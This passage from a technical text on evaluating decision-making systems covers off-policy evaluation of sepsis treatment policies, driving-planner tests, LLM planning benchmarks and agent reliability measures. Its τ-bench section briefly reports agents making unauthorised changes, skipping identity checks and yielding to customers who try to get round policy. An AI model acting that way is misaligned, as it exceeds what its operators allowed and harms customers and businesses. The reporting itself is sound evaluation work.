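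where $f$ is a simulated score and $Y$ a real one. If 1,000 simulated runs average 0.70, and the real robot scores 0.10 lower on average in 60 paired runs, the estimate is 0.60. More simulation makes the first term more precise, but the precision of the correction depends on how much the paired differences vary. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the differences vary less than the real scores alone only when their correlation is above 0.5. Below that, the team would do better to ignore the simulator.

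The experiments fit this pattern. When a robot arm picked up various toy kitchen objects, the correlation between paired scores was 0.72 and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. With another policy and four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of those positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator could evidently predict that this position was difficult, but it could predict little about which objects the robot would drop from the other three.

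This correction works for averages but helps little with rare failures. By the zero-failure rule, sixty paired runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 5%, and they include no real collision to compare with a simulated one. For rare failures, engineers have to check the parts of the simulator separately, for example by comparing braking distances on real and simulated wet floors, and then argue that accurate parts make the whole simulator accurate.

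European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, include checks of this kind. Manufacturers may validate the models of sensors, steering, brakes and traffic separately. They must identify the parameters that affect the results most and list the scenarios in which they compared the simulator with reality. Suitable measures include time to collision and the moment the car starts to brake. The rules set no general figure for how closely simulation and reality must match, so the manufacturer must justify a tolerance for each purpose. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. The United Nations regulation on automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June, also sets credibility criteria for virtual tests, according to UN News.

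The 2022 rules also do not allow approval based on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road, such as stopping for a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h. These tests give very weak estimates of a failure rate, because ten runs of a scenario without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. They are more useful as a check on the simulator. A single run in which the real car starts braking half a second later than the simulated one can cast doubt on thousands of simulated passes.

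## Judging a policy from recorded decisions

Repeated trials require a policy to act, which is sometimes too dangerous. A hospital cannot let a new dosing policy treat 3,000 patients just to measure the death rate, but it has records of the condition, doses and outcome of each patient whom doctors treated. Off-policy evaluation uses such records from one decision-maker to estimate how well another would have done. Developers of self-driving cars also test planners on recordings of human drivers, usually with simpler methods.

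### Reweighting the records

Let $\pi_b$ be the doctors' policy and $\pi_e$ the new one. A history $H$ is everything that happened to one patient, a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. Under a policy $\pi$ its probability is

$$P_\pi(H) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The value of the new policy is the average return $R(H)$ over the histories it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by the doctors' probability turns this into an average over the histories that doctors produce:

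$$V = \sum_H P_{\pi_e}(H)\,R(H) = \sum_H P_{\pi_b}(H)\,\frac{P_{\pi_e}(H)}{P_{\pi_b}(H)}\,R(H).$$

A patient's response to a dose does not depend on who chose it, so the starting and transition probabilities cancel in the fraction. Only the choices remain, and the estimate from $N$ records is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

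This method applies the importance sampling of section 6 to whole sequences of decisions. It needs no model of the disease, but it works only if doctors sometimes took each action that the new policy would take.

Suppose the new policy always picks one action per state, and doctors chose that action half the time at each of ten steps. A record matches the policy at all ten steps with probability $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 records match. Each matching record has a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero. If 7 of the 10 patients survived, the estimated survival rate is $7 \times 1{,}024 / 10{,}000 \approx 72\%$. By chance, 13 records might match instead, with 10 of those patients surviving, and the estimate would then be 102%.

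Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible estimates by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $N$. The two estimates become 70% and 77%. This introduces a bias that shrinks as the data grow, and it doesn't remove the uncertainty of a small sample. Seven survivors out of ten are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The effective sample size measures how much information is left:

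$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Ten records of equal weight have an effective sample size of 10. If one record has a weight of 50 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 1.4, because a single patient nearly determines the result.

The doctors' probabilities are another source of error, since nobody wrote them down and analysts have to estimate them from the same records. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) stresses how much the result depends on these estimates. If the true probability is 0.5 at each of ten steps and the estimate is 0.45, the resulting weight is nearly three times too large.

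### Adding a model

A model-based estimate uses the records to build a model of how patients respond to each action, then uses that model to calculate what would happen under the new policy. Every record contributes, so the estimate varies much less, but any mistakes in the model carry over into it. If doctors tried an unusual dose three times on patients in a particular state and all three lived, the model may predict that such patients will always survive that dose, and a policy trained on the model will choose it.

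Doubly robust estimators start from the model and use the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision with outcome $r_i$ and model prediction $\hat Q$,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\hat Q\bigl(s_i,\pi_e(s_i)\bigr) + w_i\bigl(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Suppose the model predicts 80% survival with a drug, doctors gave the drug to half the patients, and 70% of those survived. The correction averages $0.5 \times 2 \times (0.7 - 0.8) = -0.1$, lowering the estimate to 70%. If the model had been right, the correction would have averaged zero whatever the weights. With enough data, the estimate is therefore right if either the model or the probabilities used for the doctors' choices are right. For longer histories, the same correction applies at each step, and the weights again become extreme.

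In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested these estimators on records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

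On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate contained little information about long illnesses. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. Unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The model-based estimate was about 70 points, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time. A weighted doubly robust estimate put the learned policy ahead of the doctors. When Gottesman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling without a model, that lead vanished and the best policy appeared to be never treating anyone.

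### Causes missing from the record

Importance sampling produces the never-treat result because it evaluates that policy only on patients who received neither treatment, and they were mostly less ill. Given enough data, weighting could correct for this if the state described illness perfectly. Medical records seldom describe it that well, because a doctor may act on a sign that nobody records, such as the colour of a patient's skin.

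Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the record, but half are visibly sicker. A drug raises survival by ten percentage points in both groups, from 50% to 60% among the sicker patients and from 80% to 90% among the others. Doctors give it to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others:

| | Patients given the drug | Survivors | Patients not given it | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 400 | 240 | 100 | 50 |
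| Less sick | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Total in the record | 500 | 330 (66%) | 500 | 370 (74%) |

In the record, a helpful drug looks harmful. More patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. A doubly robust estimator gives the same wrong answer because the missing fact is absent from both its model and its weights. No statistical test on the records can establish that they include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what they base their decisions on.

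Analysts can at least calculate how much a hidden cause would matter. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimates a policy's worst-case value when the true transition probabilities may differ from the recorded ones by up to a chosen factor. On data from a sepsis simulator, its main estimate was 0.53 when no difference was allowed, 0.52 for a factor of 2 and 0.34 for a factor of 4. Someone with medical knowledge still has to decide which factor is plausible.

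### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from records is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on intensive-care data and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It sorted patients into 750 states and recommended fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Komorowski and colleagues reported that its treatment had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the recommendations.

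Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original results, a policy of giving no drugs also beat the doctors in most of the 500 runs. They argued that importance sampling can fail to test a policy on the hardest cases. If the policy recommends something unusual for patients who are likely to die, no record matches and those deaths don't count against it. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoided off-policy evaluation for a similar reason.

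Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that this explains the AI Clinician's score, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They also said that it avoids rare actions, since in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of doctors' decisions had matched its recommendation.

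The reply shows that the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-drug policy, but a 5% overlap is small for a long illness. At that rate, one record in 8,000 would match for three steps in a row, and the average patient had about 14 steps. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model of patients predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy; the actual figure was 22.5%. The close match confirms the model for the doses that doctors commonly gave, but the AI Clinician's advantage depends on doses they gave less often.

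The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is also weak. Gottesman and colleagues had already plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses for a similar policy, in a paper that came out five months before the AI Clinician and shares three of its authors. Mortality was lowest when the gap was zero, but the curve looked much the same when the policy's recommendations were replaced with random doses or no treatment. Doctors give sicker patients larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap was mainly a sign that the patient was very sick.

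Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version and showed a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. This evidence is less persuasive because, as Komorowski and colleagues objected, it comes from one patient and a different model. The criticism of the four-hour periods is stronger. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one period, the summary of that period can show normal pressure and a vasopressor, which could teach a policy to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

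Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective tests.

### Checking for dangerous doses

Records are more dependable for questions about what a policy would choose than for questions about what would happen next. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, began with a hazard analysis like those in section 2. One hazard was a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure. They ran a previously published sepsis policy, a different one from the AI Clinician, on the records of 2,160 patients and counted those with at least one jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute:

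| Policy | Patients with a large jump |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
| Original learned policy | 756 (35%) |
| Redesigned policy | 170 (8%) |

The redesign added the change from the previous dose to the network's inputs and penalised large jumps during training. Jia and colleagues judged that the redesigned policy met their requirement for jumps to be "close to clinician practice", although its rate of large jumps was still nearly three times the doctors' rate. The requirement needed a numerical limit on that rate. The rate could also change when the policy is used, because the recorded patients were responding to the doctors' doses, not the policy's.

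*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examined how often the AI Clinician made any of four unsafe choices, such as leaving low blood pressure untreated. Doctors made one of these choices at 2.2% of the recorded decision points. The AI Clinician made them about 6% less often than the doctors, and a version retrained with penalties made them 12% less often. Some of the doctors' choices may have been sensible, since doctors more often left low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

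The same study shows why off-policy values need to be checked against known facts. It estimated values of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If survival and death still counted as +100 and −100, the original AI Clinician's value would imply almost no deaths, and the doctors' value would imply that about half their patients died, far more than the 22.5% in the original data. The counts of unsafe choices are much better evidence than these values.

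### From records to patients

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied the narrower question of when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock who already receive norepinephrine. They used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, most of them for validation. Their learned rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also start at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Where treatment agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

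Comparing decisions about when to start one drug is easier than comparing full courses of dosing, and the data set is large. But at least 56% of patients never received vasopressin and would have under the rule. The result therefore depends heavily on patients whose doctors did choose vasopressin, and those doctors may have differed from the others in ways the records do not capture, such as how closely they watched their patients.

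*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies, considers the benefit larger than expected. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a combined risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.88, near the lower end of that interval. The two results are compatible, especially as good timing might help more than the drug does on average. Lesnick, who reviewed the study for physicians, found it interesting but not yet a reason to change practice.

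A randomised trial can test the timing directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes one that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and later switches them to the other threshold. An advantage for the lower threshold would support the learned rule's main recommendation, although the trial does not test the rule itself.

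The AI Clinician has moved towards bedside use in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a test in "shadow mode" at two British hospital trusts, in which the system makes recommendations that the doctors on duty don't see. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next stage, which runs the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. Shadow mode can reveal missing data, software faults and alarming recommendations for current patients, but it can't show whether patients would do better with the system, because the doctors' decisions still determine every outcome.

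### Driving along a recording

An open-loop test gives a planner each moment from a driving log and compares the path it proposes with the one the human driver took. The next moment comes from the recording whatever the planner proposes, so the car always stays on the human's path. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's path, so small errors can build up.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared the two on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score measures closeness to the human's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and similar matters in a 15-second simulation, where other cars either replay their recorded paths or react. All scores run from 0 to 100:

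| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver | 100 | 94 | 80 |

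PDM-Open came closest to the human's path, although its only inputs are the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, with no information about other road users. IDM, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, had the worst open-loop score but drove better than all four purely learned planners. In one scene, IDM took a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, which lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open followed the human's lane, but its errors accumulated and it drifted off the road.

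Open-loop scores can also improve while driving gets worse. Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open that did not receive the centre line. When they added two seconds of the car's past motion to its input, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its score in reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38. A likely reason is that continuing recent motion predicts a human driver well, but makes a car that has begun to drift keep drifting.

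PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's path and uses a network to adjust only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller never uses that part, because the planner has produced a new path by then. The adjustment doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left the driving unchanged.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, cautions that the reacting cars follow a rule similar to IDM, which may favour IDM. This can't fully explain IDM's result, since it scored almost the same when the other cars replayed their recordings. A larger limitation is that every planner received perfect information about the road and other vehicles, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems that drive from camera images.

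Open-loop error, a policy's distance from a recording, is still useful in development. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell as networks of one design grew larger. The relationship did not hold across different designs. An engineer can therefore use open-loop error to track one design as it scales, but not to choose between a rule-based planner and a learned one.

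### Partly simulated tests

NAVSIM, whose composite scores appeared in section 3, briefly simulates the proposed path instead of measuring its distance from the human driver's path. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's older score and driving scores in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator. SafeDrive had the best results on NAVSIM's safety checks but fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving.

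The planner still makes only one plan in that version of NAVSIM and never has to deal with the consequences. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes it as open-loop. The current version adds the displaced scenes mentioned in section 3 as a second stage, a method that Cao and colleagues call pseudo-simulation. Before any planner takes the test, a program renders camera images from positions around the place where the human was after four seconds, up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road. The planner then makes a new plan from each position. If its first plan ended at $\hat x$, a second-stage start at $x^i$ has the weight

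$$w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

so the starts nearest to where the planner was heading count most. As in importance sampling, existing data stand in for what the policy would have met, and the weights favour the closest matches.

Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage test's scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. The two-stage test explained about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best one-stage test, and needed a sixth as many interactions with the simulated environment as a closed-loop run. The improvement over the one-stage test is modest, and the closed-loop scores themselves came from a simulator with perfect perception. The second stage tests just one more plan, and only near the human's position. Detecting planners that go badly wrong after ten seconds, or end up far from any rendered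 image, still requires a full closed-loop test.

### When records are enough

Records can support a claim about outcomes when the old and new choices often agree, the consequences appear soon, and the records include everything that influenced the original choices. Far more records then match than in the ten-step example. With one decision and 50% agreement, 10,000 records contain about 5,000 matches, enough to estimate a survival rate of 70% to within 1.3 percentage points. With ten decisions and 90% agreement at each, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records match at every step.

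A new policy that agrees closely with the recorded decisions also changes little. Gottesman and colleagues accept this and recommend using records to find small improvements on current practice, or to identify the best of the decisions that doctors already make. They also suggest policies that offer several acceptable treatments, because more records then match the policy.

Engineers can sometimes create suitable records on purpose. Suppose the parcel robot can safely pass an obstacle on either side, and its makers have it choose a side at random and log the choice. They then know the exact probability of each action, and no hidden cause can have influenced the choice. Any delay or near miss follows within seconds, so 10,000 encounters would give a good estimate of how often a policy that always passes on the left would lead to either.

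An insulin pump's policy is harder to judge, though easier than one for treating sepsis. Blood-sugar readings arrive throughout the day, so an evaluator can score short stretches and doesn't need the policy to match the recorded decisions over weeks of treatment. But people often adjust their insulin because they are about to eat or exercise, and if the log omits this, a sensible dose can look like a mistake.

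## Tests of planning and action by language models

Most evidence about the decisions of language-model agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program scores. These agents rarely produce long records like the hospital data in section 7, because developers replace the models every few months. In a planning benchmark, the model writes a complete plan, and in a tool-use benchmark, it acts in a simulated workplace.

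### How a validator checks a plan

Testers state the task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the kinds of objects, the facts that can hold, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. A second file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The language model receives both files as text and returns a list of actions. A program called a validator then executes the actions one by one and checks whether they meet the definition of a valid plan from section 3.

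Suppose blocks A and B stand on a table, C sits on top of A, and the goal is to have A on B. A robot hand can hold one block at a time. A model proposes three steps:

| Step | Action | What it requires | Validator's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Empty hand, nothing on C | Valid; the hand now holds C |
| 2 | Pick up A | Empty hand, nothing on A | Invalid; the hand still holds C |
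| 3 | Put A on B | A in the hand, nothing on B | Not reached |

Putting C on the table after step 1 repairs the plan. People overlook such steps too. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) illustrates the notation with three blocks on a table and an empty hand, and counts "stack A on B" as a complete plan, although under the standard rules the hand must first pick up A.

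The validator needs no reference answer, so it accepts any plan that works, including one nobody expected. But it checks the plan only against the two PDDL files. If someone asks an assistant in ordinary English to rearrange a stockroom, the request must first be translated into PDDL, and the validator would not detect a mistake in that translation.

### Planning scores, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 it was hard to tell whether a language model that produced a sensible plan had worked it out or retrieved it from its general knowledge. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) therefore introduced a benchmark built from the kinds of formal tasks that researchers use to compare planners, and found that the best models of the time fell well short at generating plans. The tasks were small by today's standards. The blocks problems had at most five blocks, and none needed more than 16 steps.

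The finding no longer holds for the strongest models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest blocks problems had 477 blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a validator called VAL checked every plan. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task with random strings in place of all names, to test whether the models depended on familiar words. The numbers of tasks solved were:

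| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so these counts probably understate what language models can do now.

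Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the planner Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. In Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks and the planner solved 23. Without that domain, the planner would lead by 211 tasks to 201. In Rovers, which is about exploration vehicles, the planner solved 31 tasks and Gemini solved 16. For a team that wants to use a language model as a planner, the result in the domain most like its own is more useful than the total.

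The total also doesn't show how the systems fail. A conventional planner that can't solve a task runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that looks fine. Both count as zero in the benchmark. In a warehouse, the invalid plan is more dangerous unless a validator checks it before the robot moves, much as a shield checks single actions (section 4). Conventional planners also solved many tasks within seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. Conventional planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

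### Does renaming reveal memorised plans?

A conventional planner treats every name as an arbitrary symbol, so random names make no difference to it. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Gemini may still rely on memory despite its small drop, because renaming leaves a puzzle's structure unchanged. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it often recognised a puzzle from its structure, for instance identifying a grid with objects to push as the game Sokoban. It did this in four of the eight domains.

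Their counts allow a rough check on whether recognition helped. After renaming, Gemini's total fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four. If recalled solutions explained much of its success, the loss should have been proportionally smaller in the domains it recognised, but it was slightly larger. This is only modest evidence against memorisation, because the model may have recognised puzzles without writing that down.

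Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the facts in a set of blocks problems, leaving every solution unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with normal names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. These problems had solutions of at most 12 steps, far shorter than the solutions to many of the problems Gemini solved. However, the model's answers were limited to 2,048 tokens (fragments of text), while Gemini sometimes used 65,536 for its reasoning. The drop is therefore real for that model at that limit, but it is weak evidence about what frontier models can do.

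### Scoring agents by what they change

A validator can check a plan in advance only because the PDDL files describe everything that matters. An agent that answers customers has to find out what they want during the conversation. τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024, tests such customer service agents by having another language model play the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change a database of bookings or orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced.

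Suppose a customer wants to move a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday. To pass, the agent must leave the database with the Wednesday booking, the right charge and everything else unchanged. An agent that also cancels the return flight fails, even if its replies sounded helpful. The order in which the agent looks things up doesn't affect the result, so agents can pass using different approaches.

This comparison misses any error that doesn't affect the final state of the database. An agent that changes a booking without first checking the customer's identity produces the same final state as one that checks. If the correct response is to refuse a refund, an agent that does nothing also produces the correct final state. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole run for this kind of reason. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues,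 2026) did so on τ-bench, using a language model to search complete transcripts for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving way to customers who tried to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

### Succeeding every time

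An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail when the next customer makes the same request. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on one attempt at task $t$, and attempts are independent, then for $T$ tasks

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}.$$

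An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is $(1 + 0.8^8)/2 \approx 58\%$.

Testers have to estimate $p_t$ from a limited number of runs, and simply raising the observed rate to the power $k$ gives too high a result on average. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, an unbiased estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

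$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With four successes in five runs and $k = 2$, the estimate is 6/10, or 60%, while squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%. The estimate requires at least $k$ runs per task, so a team that runs each task five times can't use it to report pass^8.

Developers often report a measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For the agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, pass@2 is 99%. This measure is useful when a program can identify the successful attempt, as a validator can with plans, but it is misleading for refunds because the first attempt has already moved the money.

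### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and files. Each model attempted every task five times. They turned off random sampling in models where this was possible, so the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers.

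Their measure of outcome consistency works out as the average, over all tasks, of

$$1 - 4\,\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t),$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed. A task counts fully if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and zero if it succeeds half the time. The measure separates agents that the average cannot. With the true success rates in place of $\hat p_t$:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | Consistency |
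|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% | 0.68 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

The last agent is the easiest to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and send them to a person. An agent that fails every task would also have a consistency of 1, so the measure is useful only next to a success rate. With five runs, the measure also overstates the consistency of an inconsistent agent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average rather than zero.

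Consistency was low for all agents. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in different orders, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided each agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal success rate, capping the result at 1. They made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded the instructions five ways. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well. Rewording lowered the success rate more for many of them, which is surprising because the meaning stayed the same, as when "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan".

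Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its own work, which it rated after each task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Recent models were better calibrated than older ones. But an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always rates its confidence at 90% is perfectly calibrated, even though its ratings don't help a person decide which tasks to check. Discrimination, the separate ability to tell successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

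Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score and found only small gains over 24 months, even though success rates had risen much more. It is credible that reliability lagged, but the size of the gap depends on their choice of measures, and each of the 26 airline tasks accounts for nearly four percentage points. They also used only one surrounding program per benchmark. Models will become reliable if their success rates get high enough, since a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time on every task has a 99.2% chance of succeeding on all of eight attempts (pass^8). The models they tested were well short of that on these tasks.

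### The program around the model

The program that runs a language model's tool calls, often called a harness, also controls how much of the model's earlier work it can see. This matters a lot for results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and plan. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that the model solved 70% of the games.

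ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November 2026, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. The table adds two rival models, with Faisal's figures for the standard harness and ARC Prize's leaderboard figures for the adapted one:

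| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one. The amount of reasoning that testers allowed also mattered much more with the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across settings with that harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one.

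This had been disputed since the summer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for keeping that reasoning and condensing old context. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a common setup without developers' own settings makes the comparison fair. ARC Prize now reports both results, which seems right because they measure different things. A buyer who wants to compare models under equal conditions needs the standard figure. An engineer assuring a particular product should test the model in the harness that will go into service, and again when the harness changes, rather than rely on either result.

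A harness can also supply much of the skill. The one in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program and use it to plan. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, though the team reran games with weak results at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Such gains may not carry over to new situations. In an earlier test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

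### Wrong answer keys and leaked tasks

Rabanser and colleagues' study used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It left out the other 24 because Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. If each error made the correct response fail, a perfect agent would score 52% on the full set, and an agent that scored higher would have to match some of the mistakes.

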